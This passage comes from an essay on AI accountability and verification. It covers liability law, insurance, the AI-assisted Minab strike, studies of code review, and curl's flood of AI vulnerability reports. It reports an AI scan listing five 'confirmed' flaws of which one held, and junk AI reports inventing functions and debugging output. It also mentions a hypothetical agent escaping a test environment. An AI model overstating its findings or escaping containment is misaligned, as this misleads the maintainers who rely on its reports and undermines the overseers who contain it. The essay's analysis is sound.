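| Share of the loss the firm bears, ϑ | Checking effort | Cost of checking | Loss avoided | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

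A firm that bears a fifth of the loss does a fifth of the optimal amount of checking. Society still gets 36% of the possible net gain, because the first checks are the cheapest. If the firm bears half the loss, society gets 75%. So in this example, liability is worth having even when it covers only a small part of the loss. The last row shows the opposite mistake, where courts make firms pay twice the harm they do. Firms then check so much that the total cost of checking equals the total loss avoided, and society gains nothing.

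Making every firm pay for its own harm would not necessarily bring ϑ to 1, because one firm's checking also helps its competitors. Suppose ten identical firms each pay in full for the harm their own agents do, and a check by any one of them reduces the losses of all ten equally. The firm that pays for the check then saves only a tenth of what the check saves society, so for this kind of checking ϑ is 0.1. (Catalini and colleagues assume infinitely many firms, so one firm's effect on the total would be zero, and their formula works only if ϑ somehow allows for this.) Lawsuits can't correct for the benefit to competitors, but public funding for shared tools might.

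Weak liability also harms careful sellers. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, they won't pay extra for checking, and firms that check thoroughly lose business to firms that don't. Catalini and colleagues expect that strict enough liability would reverse this, leading software companies to sell a guaranteed result instead of an AI agent. A company would need enough capital to pay for failures, and good enough records of past failures to keep them rare, to do this profitably. Catalini calls this "liability as a service" and told Murray that the companies able to underwrite the risks "will be the ones that profit".

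Firms would then buy and sell liability at a price that depends partly on verification. Catalini and colleagues say that in high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis, the binding constraint is willingness to assume liability, and that only a party able to check the work cheaply will assume it. The second claim is too strong. Car insurers set premiums by looking at how often similar drivers crash, without watching their customers drive. An insurer could similarly cover AI work without inspecting most of it, as long as past failures are a good guide to future ones.

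### Losses that nobody can pay

Liability deters a firm only up to the value of its assets. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected loss to society is $10 million, but the company can lose only its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million. A precaution that costs $5 million and removes the risk is worthwhile for society but not for the company. In the model, ϑ is 0.1 even if the courts work perfectly.

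For the largest harms, the share of the damage that the responsible company could pay for falls close to zero. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $100 trillion of damage would lose everything and cover only 1% of it. If a disaster killed most people or destroyed the courts, nobody could collect anything.

Other harms escape liability even though those responsible could afford to compensate the victims. An AI system that overcharges 10 million customers by $3 each takes $30 million, but no customer will hire a lawyer over $3. Class actions, in which many victims sue together, help where the law allows them. Delay is another obstacle. If an AI-designed building material starts to crumble after thirty years, the manufacturer may no longer exist, and the managers who skipped the tests will probably have retired.

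Victims also have to show what caused the harm, which is hard when, for example, one company's AI agent uses another company's model and a third company's data, and gives bad financial advice that a person might well have given too. If victims can prove their case one time in four, the firm responsible expects to pay for a quarter of the harm. Verification and accountability depend on each other most here. Logs of what an agent did can make it possible for victims to sue, even if they don't improve the agent's work.

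### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around the judgment-proof problem. He starts from the premise that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Tort law, which lets people sue for harm that others cause them, can't remedy such harm afterwards. Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse.

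In an invented example, a company worth $20 billion releases an AI system with a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million, but the company can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. The other $98 million falls on everyone else. If a court added $980 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the company would expect to pay 10% of that, or $98 million. This would give it a reason to take the catastrophe seriously before it happened.

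The arithmetic works only if smaller accidents are common enough. If the $50 million accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $98 billion, almost five times what the company is worth. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry liability insurance. In the current version of the plan, the required insurance would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk by Weil (Harvard College, 2026). If the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself, there would be no earlier case in which to award punitive damages for that risk.

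US law would have to change in two ways. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil explains that victims must now usually prove negligence and that courts can award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The first change would be strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if the developer was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. The comparison is fair for a system that can do great harm despite its developer's precautions, but much less so for one that drafts marketing emails.

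The change to punitive damages is harder because the US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In the example, they are almost twenty times the compensation. Weil is confident about this account of current law but concedes that the remedies are much more controversial, although many of the objections come from people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that legislators would adopt the plan.

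Some critics accept the risk but want regulators to take the lead. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in *Lawfare* that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on people without their consent or compensation. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who usually knows more about the system than a regulator. But a regulator can act before anyone is hurt, which seems decisive when the harm is irreversible.

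A reader of Weil's post objected that companies that fear punitive damages might work hard to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits but do little to prevent a catastrophe, which would remove the warning signs without reducing the danger. Weil agrees that this could happen, and would therefore set the highest damages where the small accident and the catastrophe have the same cause. An AI agent that escapes from a test environment and damages another company's computers might qualify, since better containment would reduce both risks, but a chatbot that gives bad medical advice probably wouldn't.

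That reply requires a court to decide how closely an accident is related to a catastrophe that has never happened, and how likely the catastrophe was. If the chance in the example were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the right award would fall from $980 million to $98 million. Experts disagree about AI risk by much more than a factor of ten. Before Weil's plan could make developers answer for catastrophic risk, someone would have to measure that risk, which is itself a very hard verification problem.

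### The law in Europe and California

Lawmakers have so far done more about ordinary harms. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI, as a product. If a defect in an AI system injures someone or destroys their property or personal data, the manufacturer must pay even if it wasn't careless. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

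The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claim is likely to be right but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. Claims normally expire after ten years, but victims have up to twenty-five if an injury was slow to appear. A manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. Makers of new AI systems might find that defence useful.

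The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it won't help someone wrongly refused a loan by a faulty AI system. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that a company's carelessness caused such harms. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with these claims must rely on national law or on other EU rules, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

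California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. The law therefore leaves victims with a person or company to sue, though they may still lose.

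### What insurers will cover

Insurance can relieve the judgment-proof problem, because an insurer may be able to pay when the firm can't. It can also discourage carelessness, if the insurer charges careless customers more. But some insurers have been withdrawing from AI coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers leave generative AI claims out of ordinary business policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

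Other insurers see an opportunity. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling AI liability cover backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. This is close to what Catalini and colleagues predict, because the same company checks the agent and arranges the guarantee.

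Insurers are cautious partly because AI failures may happen all at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each customer has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will almost never pay more than $140 million, so it needs only a modest reserve. But suppose all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and a single flaw would affect all of them. The insurer then has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion, and otherwise owes nothing. Its average yearly payout is the same, but it needs about seventy times as much capital to be safe.

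The correlated errors that make AI checkers less useful also make AI harder to insure. Governments can step in, as the US did for nuclear power. In 1957 Congress capped the liability of reactor operators, and it later required them to share the cost of a major accident through a common pool. The cap helped to create an industry that private insurers would not have covered in full, but it left the public with the risk of damage above the cap.

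### Blaming the nearest person

Firms and armies often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve what the AI proposes. This seems to make that person accountable, even though they may have too little time, information or authority to change the outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined well-known accidents with automated systems, and the news coverage of them, and described how blame can fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator.

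In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. The driver had been looking at a phone and so deserved some of the blame. But Uber had asked one person to stay alert for hours while a car drove itself, which people do badly, and investigators also criticised the company's safety procedures. EPIC's *Moral Crumple Zones* summarises Elish's view that neither taking people out of the loop nor putting them back in describes well how people and machines share control.

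A moral crumple zone fails at deterrence in particular. Punishing an operator who couldn't have prevented the accident won't prevent the next one, and the managers who could have prevented it learn that someone else will take the blame. Blaming the operator may produce some legitimacy, at least until people find out how little the operator could do.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Other counts range from 156 to about 180. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.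 *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its own investigation.

US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. How much Maven contributed to the strike on the school is in dispute. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that military records still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some staff trusted the system's recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September 2026 article in *Outlook India*.

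*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had given a different account in March. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign said that the compound was probably on a target list that analysts had built over decades, and that those analysts had missed new walls in satellite images and public information about the school. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike, because a simple internet search would have found the school.

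The role of Anthropic's Claude model, which was part of Maven, is also unclear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But Albergotti describes the language models in Maven as tools for summarising documents, and says they are far from ready to make targeting decisions. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part Claude had played in the strike.

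Most accounts agree that the information about the site was out of date. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems weren't connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the targeting platform displayed the alerts.

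If these reports are right, verification was available, but nothing gave anyone a reason to stop and do it. The check would have taken little effort, someone had done part of it years earlier, and the software showed that it was due. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the result afterwards, because otherwise the military can't learn from its mistakes.

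Both David Petraeus, a retired US general, and Amodei have stressed that a human makes the final decision. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how much control the person had. Ten teams working around the clock to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had about 14 minutes for each target. The actual reviews were spread over a longer period because people had looked at many of the targets in advance. If investigators blamed whoever gave the last approval, that person might be a moral crumple zone for the commanders who set the pace and, according to CNN, did not respond to the warnings.

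Blaming the machine can also protect people. The writer Kevin Baker argued in the *Guardian* that calling the strike an AI error was false and convenient, because it hid the human decisions involved. In *Following up on bombing of al Minab*, Tom (2026) takes Baker's central argument to be that such systems put lethal decisions beyond accountability, whether or not anyone intends it. The Prindle Institute (2026) describes how many small errors could add up to a disaster without any one person making a mistake large enough to be held responsible for it.

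Yet most of the obstacles to the families getting an answer have nothing to do with AI. The Associated Press (2026) cites a US official who said that the military had evidence almost immediately that a school had been hit. The US government is easy to identify and can afford to pay. But US law bars most claims for harm that US forces cause in combat or abroad, and the Pentagon decides when to publish its findings. In 1988, long before such targeting systems, the US Navy shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The US eventually agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

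### Whether accountability is really scarce

Minab therefore supports an argument against the whole view. If governments decide who must answer for harm, accountability may be a legal choice rather than a scarce resource, and lawmakers could supply more of it whenever they liked.

Institutions already assign responsibility for much work that nobody fully checks. Auditors sign a company's accounts after testing a sample of its transactions. Hospitals are responsible for mistakes that nurses make when no manager is watching. A company pays for the harm its employees do at work, even if it could not have prevented the harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied existing law to a machine when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

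Lawmakers can also change whose approval is required. Utah's rule that a doctor must approve each prescription renewal had limited how many renewals patients could get. In January 2026, the state relaxed the rule in a pilot that lets an AI system renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The company behind the system carries malpractice insurance for it. When accountability limits output, it is often because of a rule like this one, which a legislature can keep or repeal.

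This argument is strong when harms are common, moderate in size and easy to trace. Existing law mostly needs only adjustments to handle them, such as the EU directive and AB 316. Firms that must pay for harm will then work out how much checking is worth buying, and AI may do a growing share of that checking.

The argument is weaker where responsibility has to mean more than a signature. A doctor who signed 1,000 AI diagnoses in an eight-hour day would have 29 seconds for each. The law could still hold the doctor responsible for all of them, but that would make the doctor a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Moving the liability to the hospital or the AI company would be better, since they can change the system and have more money. Even so, making a company liable for a $1 trillion disaster does not ensure that it can pay. Insurers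 would also lack the decades of loss records they normally use to set prices, and the records that do exist go out of date when a developer replaces its models every few months.

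## Software and security: what happened when output became cheap

Software is the first large field in which AI has multiplied output, so it is the first large test of the four views. The conditions favour the optimists, because automated tests catch many programming faults within minutes and AI does best where a machine can score the result. If checking still limits progress in software, it will probably limit fields with slower feedback even more.

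Software development also leaves good records. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before anyone merges it into the shared code. The hosting service logs who wrote each pull request, who reviewed it and how long the review took.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per person within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit anyone's use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

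The average active developer more than doubled their monthly pull requests, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

It is harder to say how much of this came from AI, because the developers who adopted it first were already more productive. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and allowed for the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. The developer's output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the method credits AI with 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, a gain of 25%. As an equation,

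log(y_it) = α_i + γ_t + β · Adopted_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of pull requests developer i submits in month t. The term α_i covers lasting differences between developers, γ_t covers anything that affected everyone that month, and ε_it is noise. Adopted_it is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, so adoption multiplies output by e^β.

He and colleagues estimated β at 0.20, an average gain of 22%. When they added a term for accumulated use, the gain was about 12% at first and reached 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Few such developers were left by early 2026, so these methods may understate the effect. Output also rose for everyone at once that year, and nobody can say how much of that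 shared rise came from AI. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by 1.5 to 2.1.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers apparently didn't meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. New features and bug fixes both grew faster than routine maintenance. Adoption raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

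### Who read the extra code

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The next table applies these percentages to the growth in volume.

| What people did with a pull request | Before, out of 100 | April 2026, out of 310 |
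|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

On these rough figures, the number of human reviews with comments rose about as fast as the number of reviewers. Almost all the remaining growth was in silent approvals and code that no colleague read. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but the typical reviewer gave twice as many of them as before and wrote no more comments. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

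The company caught up by having work bypass careful human review, which remained slower than before the surge. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review had previously taken more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

The manager in the earlier example, whose team writes a hundred changes and reads ten, faced this choice. The company stopped requiring human review, so review didn't limit its output.

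It is less clear whether the company's code got worse as a result. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, so the company probably merged more bad changes in total, even if a smaller share was bad. Reversals also reveal mostly faults that someone notices quickly, and the study has no data on service failures, security holes or how hard the code will be to maintain.

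The study also covers only one company, where conditions were favourable because it had unlimited tools and a lot of new code. He and colleagues suggest treating the gain as an upper bound. The same reasoning may apply to the strain on reviewers, since a company that adopts AI more slowly has more time to adjust.

### Whether AI reviewers relieve human ones

A survey at a much larger company suggests that the strain is common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers with heavy review loads at a multinational software company and a survey of 2,590 others. Among those who had reviewed code before AI assistance arrived, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier.

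About 82% of these developers had used AI to review code, and of those asked about its effects, 78% said it improved their reviews and 68% said it made them faster. Yet developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers have more reason to try AI. A survey can't show how they would have coped without it, so AI review may have helped them even though it hasn't removed the bottleneck.

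The interviews suggest why the reviewing load grew faster than the number of pull requests. Several reviewers described authors who couldn't explain their own code because an AI system had written it. One reviewer said that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another used to read a reliable colleague's work lightly, but now checks every change as closely as an intern's. Reviewers had saved time by trusting people, but once they couldn't tell how much of the work was the author's own, they had to go back to verifying it.

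Developers in the survey also said, by 71% to 14%, that their reviews had shifted towards larger matters such as design and intent, which would be expected if AI were removing small errors. More said that missing context in descriptions had become less common than said it had become more common. But 47% said they now more often did less thorough reviews than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often.

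*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined AI reviewers in 207 open-source projects with 1.02 million pull requests. AI agents, which can look up other code and run tools before they comment, were associated with faster decisions in most projects. Review time fell by 2.5 days per thousand lines of code, from 8.5, in projects that adopted AI gradually, and by 4.5 days, from 10.4, in those that switched rapidly to agents. Projects that had relied heavily on earlier, simpler AI reviewers saw no significant change.

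When an agent started the review or several agents took part, people usually did little more than respond to a summary. In one case, the reviewer wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. The review was fast but involved little human verification.

Zhong and colleagues also found that reviews involving AI had more "review smells", which are warning signs in the review process. Between 78% and 94% of them had at least one, against 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone. Most of the gap comes from one warning sign, which appears when a single reviewer handles at least half of an author's work. Any project that has the same AI tool read everything will trigger it. Relying on one reviewer matters if that reviewer tends to miss what the author missed, but the study didn't count bugs, so it can't show whether more of them got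 through.

### Why the studies disagree

At the company that doubled its output, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, pull requests by AI agents merged faster on average than human ones, although the difference was small, and significant for only two of the agents.

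One likely reason that pull requests written with AI merge quickly is that nobody except the author reads many of them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. Changes from people with little stake in the code received even less scrutiny than those from core members. Unreviewed work merges quickly, so short merge times don't show that checking has become easy.

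A few prolific accounts may be responsible for much of the unread work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no detectable AI use. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among the accounts that submitted the most, the review rate was below 30%.

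Researchers disagree on whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than human ones, and on whether projects accept them more often. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists studies on both sides of each question. The studies cover different tools, projects and months, and developers may give some agents easier tasks than others. The rise in the volume of code is the least disputed finding. Google has said that AI generates 75% of its new code, and GitHub counted nearly a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025, as Zhong and colleagues note. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and neither figure measures review.

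In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they had expected to be faster. The trial is still good evidence that developers misjudge their own speed, but it is out of date as a measure of how AI affects that speed. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 but later reported that its data were unreliable, because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Those developers were probably the ones AI helped most, so the results would understate its benefit. METR says, in a passage quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that it has only very weak evidence of how much.

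### How curl lost one checking problem and gained another

Security is a clearer test, because a report of a flaw is either right or wrong and someone has to find out which. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. A handful of maintainers look after its code, which is about 176,000 lines long.

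During 2025, people hoping for a reward sent curl many worthless AI-written reports. A typical one, which Stenberg showed in a talk in October 2026, described a function that doesn't exist, a crash that doesn't happen and invented output from a debugging tool. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg tried a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried banning users, who could open new accounts, and public shaming, which helped only a little. The project closed its reward scheme at the start of February 2026.

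The reports changed the next month. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the junk had practically stopped, although almost every report still showed signs of AI. The maintainers now confirmed 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same rate as before AI, and many of the rest described real bugs that posed no security risk.

Better AI probably explains most of the improvement in the reports, although ending the rewards must have discouraged some people from sending junk. More than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same flood of good reports, and they are unlikely to have all recently stopped paying for them.

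But good reports came faster than bad ones ever had. By late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes a team under more strain than at any time in the project's thirty years. In his slides for the October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that each report takes hours to days to assess, better reports take longer, and the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. At five hours each, one report a day takes 35 hours a week, nearly a full-time job, and at two working days each it takes nearly three people.

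Better AI made each security report more useful but harder to check. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist by searching the code, but when a report describes real behaviour in correct detail, the maintainer has to judge whether an attacker could use it, whether the documentation already warns of it, and whether anyone runs the program that way.

AI has been weakest at that judgment. In May, curl's maintainers received a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. They spent hours on the list and agreed with one. Of the other four, three described documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug. In early June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, finished a week of work on curl's code and gave the team a list of 22 issues. A week later, Stenberg reported that the team was treating one of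 them as a confirmed vulnerability. In the October slides, Stenberg still called AI "great at finding bugs" but weak at understanding security context.

Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. They used the time to review waiting pull requests, work on neglected parts of the code and rest. Stenberg (2026) called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Reports resumed in August, and by October the key maintainers were again close to their limit. From 26 October, curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders could help assess them, although this also gives attackers earlier notice of those flaws.

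The curl project's announcements add up to about 67 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by mid-October. In April, Stenberg had expected closer to 50 for the whole year.

Large companies have seen similar jumps. Stenberg's slides list some of the patches from spring 2026. Google fixed 127 flaws in Chrome, up from 30, Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox, and Microsoft fixed a near-record 167. The slides also quote Contrast Security, which has an interest in the subject because it sells security software. It scanned a 1.8-million-line business application with AI for $315 and got 3,560 findings. Assessing them at an assumed 30 minutes each would take an engineer 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan.

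### From a confirmed flaw to a safe installation

Assessing reports takes most of the maintainers' time, but it isn't necessarily what delays the fix for users. On 15 September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws found in curl for years, which in rare conditions could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours. They released the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report and two weeks sooner than planned.

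The team also spent part of that month on verification, since it didn't want to introduce new faults by hurrying. As soon as curl publishes a fix, researchers run AI models over it to look for anything it missed.

Even then, a published fix protects nobody until someone installs it. A large US power company once asked Stenberg to help it update a copy of curl's library that a scanner had flagged on its Windows machines. He couldn't, because another application had installed it. Thousands of Windows programs come with their own copies, and only whoever built a copy can safely replace it. The power company knew about the flaw and a repaired version existed, but it first had to work out which supplier was responsible for its copy.

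Installing patches quickly is also risky, because a patch can break a working system. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines had to cancel thousands of flights.

An organisation can test each patch before installing it, but the known flaw then stays open for longer. AI makes this trade-off harder because it increases the number of patches to test, and attackers can use the same tools to find the flaws that are still open.

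### Whether users gained anyway

Users of curl almost certainly benefited. Nearly all the flaws that AI found were already in the code, and attackers with the same tools could have found them too. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, other AI tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl. AI reviewers also regularly catch mistakes in new code before the maintainers merge it, and Stenberg says they add to human review without replacing it.

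The average report is becoming less useful, though. Many recent ones describe strange combinations of settings that real applications are unlikely to use. Each takes about as much work to assess as a serious one, and curl can't ignore them, because the rules for numbering vulnerabilities let a rejected reporter appeal and have another body issue the number. At some point, assessing an extra report takes more work than the report is worth, even when it is correct.

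It is harder to tell whether customers benefited at the company that doubled its pull requests, because He and colleagues counted features but could not measure their value. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on its main AI coding tool, or about $19 per pull request. That would pay for less than twelve minutes of review by an engineer who costs $100 an hour. The company would therefore gain even if many of the extra changes were worth little, provided that few of them did serious damage. The same condition applied in the earlier example, and the study's data can't show whether it held here.

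### How the four views fare

Much of the evidence fits the view that human verification is scarce. Commented reviews grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers, and curl's maintainers ran out of time as reports kept arriving. The firm also shipped unread work, as the view predicts. But neither case shows the large hidden losses that Catalini and colleagues expect. Those losses could still appear, because two years is a short time in the life of a software system.

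The weak-link view better explains the order of events. When worthless reports stopped, the effort of assessing good ones became the limit. The next limits were release schedules and old copies of software that nobody could replace. More reviewers would have helped curl a great deal but not the power company.

Optimists can point out that AI solved a checking problem that bans, forms and public shaming had not, and at some companies it now does most of the first reading of new code. In both cases, the same progress also left more work waiting for a person. AI will reduce that person's workload only if its ability to judge work improves faster than it adds new work. Since March, curl has received few worthless reports, but in April its maintainers still confirmed only about one report in six as a vulnerability.

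Accountability deterred one developer, whom Newman and colleagues interviewed, from running AI review on other people's code, because whoever ran it became responsible for checking its findings. Organisations have taken opposite positions on who must answer for a change. Debian, which produces a version of Linux, requires human review of every pull request, while the company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code. Companies all over the world get most of the benefit of curl's checking but pay almost nothing towards it. None of them bought a support contract when curl announced its month off, even though paying customers would still have had help.

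### How to tell when review stops being the limit

How long changes wait for a careful review is a more useful measure than merge speed or the number of AI reviews, as long as the share of changes reviewed carefully holds steady. A company can merge faster by reading less, and the number of AI reviews measures only activity. At the company that doubled its output, changes waited longer for a careful review than before, and the share that got one had halved.

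A company could also test whether human review still matters. It could pick low-risk changes at random, have people review half of them, leave the other half to AI and automated tests, and count the faults found in each group over the following year. If 2% of the human-reviewed changes were faulty, the company would need about 3,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3% in the other. The company in He and colleagues' study averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect enough in a few months even if only a third of them were low-risk. If the two groups were about equally faulty, human review would add little for that kind of change. The result wouldn't apply to riskier code, and the company would have to repeat the test when it changed models.

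The main measure to track for security reports is how many hours maintainers spend per confirmed flaw. If AI gets better at telling dangerous flaws from harmless bugs, those hours should fall and the backlog should shrink, even while reports keep coming. Maintainers could then check a sample of the AI's decisions, including some of the reports it rejected, instead of assessing every report themselves. The time between a fix and its installation is worth measuring separately, because it may stay long however good the assessment becomes.

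## Whether people can keep checking AI work

Curl's maintainers knew how to assess security reports but ran out of time to do it. In other workplaces, people have time to check AI work but don't, or may be losing the skill to check it well. Whether human verification is the scarce input depends on how much good checking people can and will do.

### What checking takes out of people

Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, calls the time and mental effort of checking AI output a "verification burden". In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), Feigh compares the job to supervising a very fast intern who sounds equally sure of good and bad work.

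There is no obvious point at which to stop checking a report, because the checker doesn't know whether it contains a mistake, where the mistake might be or what it would look like. The writer at least knows roughly when the report is finished. Checking feels like wasted time when it turns up nothing, and when it turns up a mistake, there is a correction to make and another check to do. People are less likely to fix a mistake if the fix is a lot of work.

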